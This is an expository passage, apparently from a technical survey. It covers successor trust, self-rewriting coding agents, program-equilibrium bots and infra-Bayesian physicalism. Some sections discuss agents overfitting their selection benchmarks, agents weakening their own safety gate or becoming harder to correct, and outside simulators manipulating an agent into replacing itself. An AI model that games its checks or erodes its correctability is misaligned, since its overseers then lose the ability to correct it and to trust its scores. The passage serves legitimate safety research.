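The theorems take the agent's identity as given. They start with a single policy $\pi^*$ and a list of observations, and whoever sets up the decision problem determines which agent-moments follow that policy. The formalism has no procedure for deciding whether another machine is one of them. Dai's version comes closer, because the agent searches the world program for places where its algorithm runs and also counts any subroutine that is logically equivalent to it. But Dai relies on a "mathematical intuition" module to recognize the equivalence and does not specify the module's design.

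If the problem's author includes candidate (a), P on a second machine, then (a) is $\pi^*$ facing other observations, and P can trust it as it trusts its later self. That trust depends on the coordination assumptions, which are harder to accept for two robots that have to share aisles. Candidate (b), the rewritten program with the same behaviour, has the same effective policy as P, so under Policy Fairness P is indifferent between keeping its code and becoming (b).

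Candidate (d), the robot with false memories, does better here than it did under proof-based approval. Memories are part of the observation, and P chose its response to each observation using its prior, which can assign some probability to a memory being false. P might well give up resources to keep someone from planting the memories, but it still wouldn't want to change what (d) does once it has them.

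The theorems do not cover the better planner (c). They assume an agent that already finds the best action according to its own probabilities, but (c) improves on P because P cannot finish its calculations. Installing (c) would also change many policy-points at once. P would certainly want to modify (f), the version with the flipped sign, even if its code barely differs from P's.

The remaining program is (e), the strangers' program. By Demski and colleagues' definition, P trusts (e) if it expects that no available change to (e) would get more parcels to the dock on time. This depends on (e)'s actions, not its ancestry. Likewise, people can trust an AI system if they would have no reason to want its decisions to be different, and an AI system that trusts people in this sense will not interfere when someone comes to modify it or shut it down.

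The definition covers (e), but the proof of Theorem 3 does not apply to it. P could rely on its later self because it knew that its later self would use the same formula, prior and utility function. P does not know this about (e), which strangers wrote. Before leaving (e) alone with the parcels, P would need evidence about what (e) does, from reading its code or watching it work.

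## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep what tests well

A robot that cannot prove anything useful about a successor can still test it. Several research groups have built *coding agents* that improve themselves this way. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Since the agent itself consists of code, it can work on its own files like any others.

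*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known example, the DGM. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proofs that Zhang and colleagues consider impossible in practice, so the DGM uses benchmark tests instead.

### The loop

The DGM starts with one simple agent that can run shell commands and edit files. An outer program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent at random from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
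2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
3. The outer program tests the child on ten benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

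$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets almost the same weight, 0.047, so weak agents keep a real chance of being developed further.

The agent can edit its own prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model or the outer program that keeps the archive and picks the parents.

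The parent stays in the archive while the outer program tests its child in an isolated environment, so a bad rewrite does not destroy the agent that made it. This matters because only 51.3% of the agents generated in one run could still edit code.

### What the tests showed

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. The first agent could only overwrite whole files. Its descendants could replace particular passages, make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

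The comparison runs used the same SWE-bench tasks and a subset of 50 Polyglot tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The system made almost no progress without the archive. With the archive but no self-modification, it still gained 19 of the full DGM's 30 points on SWE-bench, so much of the improvement came from searching through many versions, regardless of which agent wrote them. The other 11 points are some evidence that better agents are also better at editing agents. A SWE-bench run is hard to repeat because it takes two weeks and costs about $22,000, but three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with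 a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The archive seems to help because progress isn't steady. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage.

A child agent can score well on a benchmark without being any better at the task the benchmark is meant to measure. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues took the agent that scored best on SWE-bench and tested it on the Polyglot tasks, which had played no part in its selection. It solved 28.9% of them, about twice as many as the first agent did.

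### Judging a version by its descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that agents that code better also produce better successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the score that guides the DGM's choice of parents with the best result among each agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285.

Their own system, HGM, judges an agent by its *clade*, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up all the test results in the clade $C(a)$ of agent $a$:

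$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed in }C(a)}{\text{tests passed in }C(a)+\text{tests failed in }C(a)}.$$

CMP stands for *clade metaproductivity*. Suppose agent X passes 6 of its 10 tests, and its only child passes 3 of 20. Agent Y passes 4 of 10, and its two children pass 14 of 20 each. The DGM's weights favour X by about four to one. HGM adds each agent's results to its children's, which gives X a value of 9/30, or 0.30, and Y a value of 32/50, or 0.64, so it is more likely to develop Y. In the same experiment, HGM's estimate correlated at 0.778 with the best descendant's result, after the researchers removed the test results that would have made the comparison circular.

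HGM also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one again, so it can abandon a poor agent after a few failures. Both HGM and the DGM started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks. HGM reached 56.7% and the DGM 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The larger difference was in computing time, with HGM using 517 processor-hours and the DGM 1,231.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove a link with the original Gödel machine. They define the true value of a clade as the expected score of the best agent it will contain when the search ends. A system that knew this value exactly could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that:

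- only the final agent's score matters;
- tests are repeatable;
- proofs cost nothing;
- every modification uses up the same amount of the budget.

These conditions fit a laboratory search much better than a warehouse, where P has to deliver parcels while it changes. HGM also estimates the clade's value from its average test result instead of its expected best score, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

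### Changing the editor and removing the tests

The DGM uses a fixed procedure to write the instructions for each change. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this procedure part of the program the agent can edit, so the agent can change how it proposes improvements as well as how it solves tasks.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, remove benchmark tests from the self-improvement loop. Their system, ELITE, prompts the current agent for seven different improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. A language model then reads the resulting programs, looks for changes that work together, and writes a new version that combines them. In one case, it combined a version that could read a command's full output with another that reported whether the command had succeeded.

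ELITE still checks that each program runs and has the parts an agent needs. If the combined version fails these checks, ELITE keeps the parent. The table gives average scores over three runs with the same language model. The DGM and HGM selected their agents using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and the Pro column reports results on those same tasks.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
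|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM's large gain on Pro did not carry over to either of the other benchmarks, which suggests that its agents had adapted to the tasks used to select them. ELITE had no test results to adapt to, and its gains carried over better. The method also worked with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a different starting program, raising the Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%.

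ELITE is "evaluation-free" only in a limited sense, because it relies on the language model's judgement of code and on checks that a program works. When Ren and colleagues removed those checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Even with the checks, two of the five accepted updates in one run lowered the score.

### What a test can guarantee

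Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic test can be right about every possible update. They consider a *gate*, a program that examines an agent and a proposed successor and always answers "accept" or "reject". Let $p$ be an agent that fails some task. The proof constructs a successor $q$ that contains its own code and does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$.
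2. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ fails the task.
3. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ succeeds.

The gate therefore either accepts a successor that is no better or rejects one that is better. Letting the gate choose randomly doesn't help, even if it only has to be right with probability 2/3 for each pair.

The theorem allows a gate that accepts only genuine improvements but misses some of them, which is how the Gödel machine works. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can work perfectly if it only has to compare scores on tests with a fixed time limit, for a fixed number of candidates. But they construct a series of updates that each raise this limited score while lowering the true one.

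Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition for an update to raise the expected score over all the tasks that users bring. Agents usually rewrite themselves in response to failures, and a repair can break something that used to work. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, and let $L$ be the contribution to the overall score from improvement on failed tasks. Let $\delta$ be the largest average change, up or down, that the rule allows on tasks the agent already solves. Then

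$$\text{overall gain}\;\ge\; L-(1-Z)\,\delta,$$

so the update is an improvement if $L>(1-Z)\delta$.

Suppose P delivers 60% of its parcels on time and allows an average change of 0.05 on those. The possible loss is $0.6\times0.05=0.03$. The repair must therefore raise the success rate on the other 40% by more than 7.5 percentage points, since $0.4\times0.075=0.03$.

The agent can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues' rule also requires a margin for measurement error. If users keep bringing the same kinds of task and the agent collects suitable test data for each update, the guaranteed gains add up over many generations with high probability. The rule becomes useless near a perfect score. If P fails only 5% of the time, $L$ can be at most 0.05, and the possible loss is 0.0475. Even a small measurement error then prevents the agent from approving an update.

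Cai and colleagues construct an update that improves the agent but leaves it unable to generate another acceptable update. HGM's use of descendants is meant to detect this kind of problem, but it can do so only after some descendants exist.

The fixed language model may impose its own limit. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, note that if the score has a maximum, gains must eventually shrink because their total cannot exceed the difference between the starting score and the maximum. They suggest that rewriting the surrounding program can extend what an agent can do until it reaches the model's limit, but they have not tested this.

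*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the DGM's code and archive as changeable data and its language model as a fixed resource. In that description, one unchanging program with the same resources could simulate the whole run, including every rewrite. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes recursive self-improvement from unbounded self-improvement.

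### The utility-learning tension

An agent can also harm itself by becoming too flexible. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that enlarge their own hypothesis class, which here means a set of prediction rules rather than a set of possible worlds.

Suppose P predicts whether a parcel will be late from its weight alone. It puts the weight into a polynomial and predicts "late" if the result is positive. A polynomial of degree $d$ can reproduce any pattern of labels on $d+1$ different weights. With ten past parcels and a polynomial of degree 9, P can match its records perfectly even if someone chose the labels by tossing a coin. The perfect match is therefore no evidence that P will predict the eleventh parcel correctly.

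If an agent raises the degree whenever doing so increases its utility on the data it has, it can approve every step and still end up unable to learn from any finite amount of data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this conflict the *utility-learning tension*.

They measure a class's capacity by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For the polynomials, it is $d+1$. Let $G$ contain every prediction rule in every class that the agent could reach by following its own method of self-modification. The ability to learn survives if and only if

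$$\mathrm{VC}(G)\le K \quad\text{for some finite } K.$$

"Learning" here means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever process generates the data. Large neural networks often predict well without a useful guarantee of this kind, so an agent that loses the guarantee might still learn in practice.

The limit has to apply to all the reachable classes together. An agent could have only one prediction rule at a time, which is the smallest possible capacity, and still choose among infinitely many rules by repeatedly rewriting itself.

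The theorem does not imply that every self-improving agent will exceed the limit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent will do so if it can always find a change that adds capacity without worsening its fit to the data, and if its utility function rewards capacity directly. An agent without that reward can still exceed the limit if nothing stops it.

Their remedy, the *Two-Gate rule*, accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The new version must reduce error on separate validation data by a margin that allows for sampling error, and its prediction rules must stay within a family of limited capacity that the designers fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount $\tau$. If the error starts at 0.30, the best possible error within the family is 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.02, the agent can make at most ten changes.

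The rule works only if the agent cannot weaken it. An agent that seeks more capacity has a reason to remove the limit, so the designers must either put the gate out of its reach or require every change to the gate to preserve the limit. This is similar to the fixed checker between P's planner and its motors, and it leaves the same question of how to improve the part that does the checking.

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), the same researchers apply the idea to human oversight. They call an agent *teachable* if it can still learn from correction after any self-modification its designers permit. For example, an agent might learn from both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually give the corrections less weight. It could keep performing well while becoming harder to correct, and tests of its current behaviour might not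 reveal the change.

### The outer program decides what counts as a child

*Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) compares several of these systems by how much of themselves they can edit. None of these systems has to recognise its successors. In the DGM, a successor is whatever the outer program records as a child. The outer program assigns each change to a particular agent and receives the resulting code, so it can link parent and child without comparing the two programs.

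If P ran in such a system and returned its code unchanged, the outer program would record the result as a child, although it is an exact copy like candidate (a). If P replaced all its code with the strangers' program (e), the result would also count as a child, provided the new program could edit code. The flipped-sign version (f) could also join the archive, with a low score if the benchmark measured punctuality. A child with false memories of its origins, like (d), would keep its correct place in the family tree because the outer program stores the ancestry.

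HGM depends on this record even more heavily. If two branches produced identical programs, HGM would add up their descendants' results separately and could give the two programs very different values. Neither program would have to notice that the other was its copy. P has no such record in the warehouse, so when it meets an unfamiliar machine behind the shelving, it has to work out from the machine's code or behaviour whether the two are related.

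## Programs that recognise each other by reading code

P may be able to read the source code of the machine behind the shelving. It could then check whether the code matches its own, or try to predict from the code what the machine will do. Game theorists and logicians have compared these approaches using the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose P and the other robot share an aisle. Each cooperates by keeping the aisle clear and defects by stacking its own parcels there. The table gives the extra parcels each robot delivers, with P's first.

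| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| P cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| P defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

P delivers more by defecting, whatever the other robot does. If they play once and know nothing about each other, both defect and get 1, although 3 would be better for both. This changes if each player is a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither designer could do better by submitting a different program.

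### Matching the text

The simplest cooperative program, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other = my_source: return C
    return D
```

Here `my_source` is CliqueBot's own text. Two identical CliqueBots get 3 each. A designer who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

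Renaming the variable `other` to `opponent` in one of the programs makes their texts differ, so both defect and get 1. If the edited program still compares its opponent with the old text, it cooperates and gets 0, while the original defects and gets 5. Even adding a comment ends cooperation, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

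A designer could give CliqueBot a list of other texts to accept. But the designer would then have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and CliqueBot could not judge a program the designer hadn't thought of.

### Proving what the other program will do

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is a proof and otherwise defects, regardless of how the opponent's code is worded. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

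Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this result is less obvious. Each program's search seems to depend on the outcome of the other's, so one might expect both to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Let $A$ mean "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and $B$ mean "the second cooperates with the first". As before, $\Box$ means "PA proves".

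1. The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the first one does. PA can see this from the code, so it proves $\Box A \to B$.
2. In the same way, PA proves $\Box B \to A$.
3. If PA proves "$A$ and $B$", it proves each half, and by steps 1 and 2 both programs cooperate. PA can follow this reasoning too, so it proves $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A \land B$.
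5. Both searches find the proof they need, and both programs cooperate.

In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that made its own conclusion true cost the agent five dollars. Here the same mechanism gives each robot two more parcels than it would get from mutual defection.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same one that shows two FairBots cooperate, with cooperation and defection swapped.

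FairBot also defects against CUPOD, which cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) for versions that search for proofs up to the same length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and each proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

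FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language, or with one that uses a different proof system if the two systems share enough basic principles. It is what Barasz and colleagues call a *modal agent*, one whose choices depend only on what it can prove about how the opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. If PA proves that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike. FairBot therefore doesn't have to establish whether its opponent is a copy or assume that similar agents choose alike.

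### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates whatever it reads. This earns FairBot 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects this with a second condition. It cooperates only if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

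CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

The second condition needs the extra axiom because of opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so the argument has to assume that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. With the axiom added, PrudentBot can prove that both FairBot and its own copy meet the second condition, and the rest of the argument for cooperation is the same as for two FairBots.

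The table shows how many parcels the program on the left gets against each opponent.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must refer to a third program, such as DefectBot, to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. An agent that checks only whether its opponent cooperates with it gets the same result for both, so it cannot treat them differently.

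Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot against the objection that it is unkind. They say we should not imagine a trusting person in its place. A cold virus "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, and nobody thinks the host should repay it by going out to infect friends. This seems right for viruses but is less convincing if CooperateBot has an owner who could replace it after seeing the result, though in that case the robots are no longer playing just once.

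No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the code it reads. For example, an opponent could cooperate with every program except PrudentBot.

### Searches that have to stop

No one could run FairBot as defined, because its search through all possible proofs never ends if there is nothing to find. Critch's version, FairBot$_k$, searches only proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate.

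The limit on proof length matters even against trivial opponents. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD plays DefectBot with a limit of 10 characters. It cannot write out the proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

To show that two copies of FairBot$_k$ still cooperate, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, such as "two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate", and let $\Box_n$ mean "has a proof of at most $n$ characters". If the proof system proves

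$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\quad\text{for every } k,$$

then it also proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold. The allowance $f(k)$ must grow faster than the logarithm of $k$ if the system encodes its proofs efficiently, because a proof about a particular $k$ has to write that number out. FairBot$_k$ has the much larger allowance $f(k)=k$, so its copies cooperate once $k$ is large enough. The result extends to pairs of different programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation, provided that they search further when the opponent's code is longer.

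Duclaux and colleagues have proved in the proof checker Lean that two FairBot$_k$ programs cooperate. How large $k$ must be in practice is still unknown, and *Math for AI safety* lists it as an open problem. A designer with a fixed amount of computing time therefore can't yet tell whether two FairBots would find their proof in time.

PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way. Against FairBot$_k$, its second condition requires a proof that a search of $k$ characters fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof does not always fit within $k$ characters. The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this problem by using a stronger proof system, but a limited one can only extend its search to longer proofs. How much longer depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. Barasz and colleagues expected all of their results to carry over to limited searches, which now seems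 much more likely for FairBot than for PrudentBot.

### Running the other program

P could also run the other robot's program and copy its choice. Two programs that did only this would run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot* avoids this by cooperating with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise running the opponent's program and copying its choice. If $\varepsilon=0.05$, two such programs produce a chain of about 20 simulations on average. The last one cooperates, and all the others copy it. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.2, which is less than a cooperator gets.

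This works less well with more players. With three, each program has to simulate the other two, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls the result a hydra of simulations.

The methods based on proof and simulation are compatible. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that four programs all cooperate with one another: FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a little randomness, and a program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other will too". CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The compatibility of the other four is reassuring for a designer who cannot know which method other designers have chosen.

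### Seeing only a similarity score

Companies may not want to show each other their robots' code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study programs that receive only a number measuring how different they are from each other.

In their simplest example, each robot has a threshold $\theta$ and cooperates if the number it sees is at most $\theta$. That number is

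$$|\theta_1-\theta_2|+Z,$$

where $Z$ is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each robot. If both thresholds are 1, both robots always cooperate. If P lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, but the difference between the thresholds also makes the other robot defect 10% of the time.

Whether this deters P depends on the payoffs. In the paper's example, a lone defector gets 4, and lowering the threshold reduces P's average from 3 to 2.90. With a payoff of 5, as in the shared aisle, P's average rises to 3.08, so P gains by lowering its threshold and the arrangement fails. A more sensitive measure would restore the arrangement. If the difference between the thresholds counted double, lowering the threshold to 0.9 would make the other robot defect 20% of the time, and P's average would fall from 3 to 2.94.

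The paper proves a general theorem that if an outcome gives each player more than the other could hold them down to, some measure of difference between programs makes it an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives each player 3, and the other could hold them down to 1. But the measure used in the proof is 0 for the intended pair of programs and 1 for any other pair, which makes it as strict as CliqueBot. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a natural measure of similarity would work in a given game.

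The paper's experiments are more encouraging. They used neural networks playing a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, and measured how differently two networks responded to sample inputs. When each network only learned the best response to the other, they generally ended up defecting. When each network was trained beforehand to do well against its own copy and against random networks, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The average score across all 28 runs was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and full defection −5.

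### Finding an agent inside a world model

In these games, P knows which program is the other player. An embedded agent may instead have a model of the whole warehouse and need to find out whether its own program is running inside it. The researcher Adam Shimi treated this as a question about two Turing machines, one for the agent and one for the world model.

A Turing machine has a finite number of states. In each state it reads a symbol on its tape, writes a symbol, moves along the tape or stays put, and goes to its next state. We can draw the machine as a diagram, with a point for each state and a labelled arrow for each move. Shimi wanted a way to match the agent's diagram to part of the world model's diagram that allows for three facts about embedded agents:

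- The agent can stop, for example because it drops an anvil on itself.
- It runs alongside the world, which does not pause while the agent thinks.
- The world can interrupt it in the middle of a calculation.

Shimi's first proposal, a *simulation embedding*, pairs states of the agent with states of the world model. Every starting state of the agent must be paired. If $p$ is paired with $q$ and the agent has an arrow labelled $\alpha$ from $p$ to $p'$, the world model must have an arrow with the same label from $q$ to some state $q'$ that is paired with $p'$.

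If we follow the arrows from the agent's starting state, we find a replica of the agent inside the world model. The agent's diagram specifies a move for every symbol it might read, so once the replica starts, the world model can do nothing else until the replica finishes. The world model may run the replica only once, which meets the first requirement, but it fails the other two because the rest of the world stops while the replica runs.

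A *weak simulation embedding* lets the world model take other steps between the agent's moves. After each matching move, there only has to be some path to a partner of the agent's next state. For instance, a processor could switch between running P's planner and running the software for P's camera. The world model need not follow the path to its end, so it can also interrupt the agent permanently. This version meets all three requirements.

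Both versions still depend on how the agent is written. If (b) is running in the warehouse, P may find no match for its own diagram, even though (b) does everything P does. Shimi's third version therefore accepts a weak embedding of any machine that computes the same function as the agent.

| Version | Agent can stop | Runs alongside the world | World can interrupt it | Ignores how the agent is written | A program can check it |
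|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation embedding | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Weak simulation embedding | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Weak embedding up to equivalence | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Shimi had no exact algorithm for checking the weak version, but one seems easy to give. Start with every possible pair of states, remove those that break the rule, and repeat until nothing changes. The diagrams are finite, so this must end. All three versions compare the machines from outside, so they do not explain how an agent would recognise itself while it is part of the model it is searching. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism approaches that search with a different construction, the bridge transform.)

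### Why no program can always match by function

The third version fails because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. To see why, take any program $X$ and build a variant of P that does the following after a history of $n$ steps:

1. It runs $X$ for $n$ steps.
2. If $X$ has not finished, it acts as P would.
3. If $X$ has finished, it does something else.

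The variant always produces an action if P does. It behaves like P after every history if and only if $X$ never finishes. A perfect test for equivalence would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

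A robot with a fixed lifetime could in principle compare two programs on every history it might encounter, but a lifetime of only 1,000 yes-or-no observations has about $10^{301}$ possible histories.

FairBot$_k$ avoids the problem by defecting whenever it finds no proof within its limit that the other program will cooperate. It will therefore miss some programs that would have cooperated, but it never cooperates with one that defects. It has to establish only what the opponent does in this game, not whether the two programs behave the same on every input.

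### Testing the robot's six candidates

Suppose P follows FairBot$_k$ in the shared aisle, with $k$ large enough for two copies to cooperate. The table compares P with each candidate. "Structure" means that P's state diagram has a simulation embedding in the candidate's.

| Candidate | Exact text | Structure | Function | Provably keeps the aisle clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) P on a second machine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
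| (b) P rewritten, same behaviour | no | only if the rewrite leaves the diagram alone | yes | yes, if the proof is short enough |
| (c) P with a better planner | no | no | no | if it has a suitable aisle rule |
| (d) P with false memories | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the aisle rule ignores memories |
| (e) The strangers' program | no | no | no | if it has a suitable aisle rule |
| (f) P with a flipped sign | no | no | no | yes, if the aisle rule ignores the goal |

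Making the textual test less strict does not help. Suppose P has 10,000 lines and accepts any program that shares at least 99% of them. Candidate (f) differs in one line, so it shares 99.99% and passes. If (b) merely renames a variable that appears on 300 lines, it shares 97% and fails. Any cutoff low enough to admit (b) also admits (f).

Loosening the structural test can cause the same mistake. The flipped sign may only swap two arrows, so that the robot keeps the plans it should discard and vice versa. The strict simulation embedding would normally reject this. The weak version can accept it, because a robot that repeats the same cycle has a path from almost any state to any other, including from "discard" to "keep".

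A score based on behaviour does better. If P compares what two programs do in 1,000 sample situations, (b) matches every time, and (f) soon shows a preference for late parcels. Such a score can still miss rare differences. If a program behaves differently from P in only one situation in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of revealing the difference.

None of the four tests detects the false memories in (d), unless the textual comparison includes memory as well as the program. P would have to check (d)'s record against what happened.

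The last column also shows that a proof about one behaviour may not cover others. If the aisle rule does not depend on the goal, P can prove that (f) will keep the aisle clear, and P gains by cooperating with it. P should still never let (f) run the warehouse, because a proof about the aisle does not show that the parcels will arrive on time.

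## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent that searches the universe for its own program

Reading source code helps P only once it has found something that runs code. A physical description of the warehouse lists shelves, circuit boards and electric charges, but labels none of them "P". In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel present a theory of an agent that starts from such a description and searches it for its own program. They offer the theory as an answer to the problem of *naturalized induction*, which is how an agent can learn about the world when no fixed boundary separates it from the world.

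### Bridge rules and the towel over the camera

Physics describes the world from no particular viewpoint, so a theory of quantum fields does not mention P's camera. But AIXI judges a hypothesis by how well it predicts percepts, so it cannot use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. It has to add *bridge rules*, which translate fields and particles into pixel values, and motor commands into the movement of particles. The laws may fit on a page, but Kosoy called the translation "monstrous" in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, from 2022.

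Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra length can hurt practical learners far more than it hurts a Solomonoff predictor. A Solomonoff predictor that needs a thousand more bits to locate itself makes roughly a thousand bits' worth of additional mistakes and then predicts well. But if an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password, each further binary digit doubles the number of passwords it may have to try.

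Long bridge rules also distort what the agent believes. Suppose someone throws a towel over P's camera and every pixel turns black. A rival to ordinary physics, which no physicist would take seriously, matches it except that a constant of nature changes once all the pixels go black. In terms of pixels, "all black" is very short to describe. If the exception adds 10 bits, the rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. Nothing P sees through an uncovered camera can lower that ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until the pixels go black. In terms of particles, the rival would be far longer, because it would have to single out one camera from everything else in the universe.

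Bridge rules also expose an agent's choice of successor to manipulation. In a scenario due to Paul Christiano, intelligent beings in another universe simulate P's percepts and store the results where a short rule can pick them out, for instance in the spins of electrons. The hypothesis that P is in the simulation then needs shorter bridge rules than the true hypothesis. If they are 100 bits shorter, P gives the simulation $2^{100}$ times as much weight, so the simulators control what P expects. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, they make something wonderful happen in the simulation if P replaces itself with a program of their choice, and something terrible happen if it refuses. The prediction fails in the real world, but by then P has already replaced itself with their program. Kosoy and Appel think such attacks remain possible against their own agent, but because it has no penalty for bridge rules,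 the false hypothesis is no longer overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

### Sets of probability distributions

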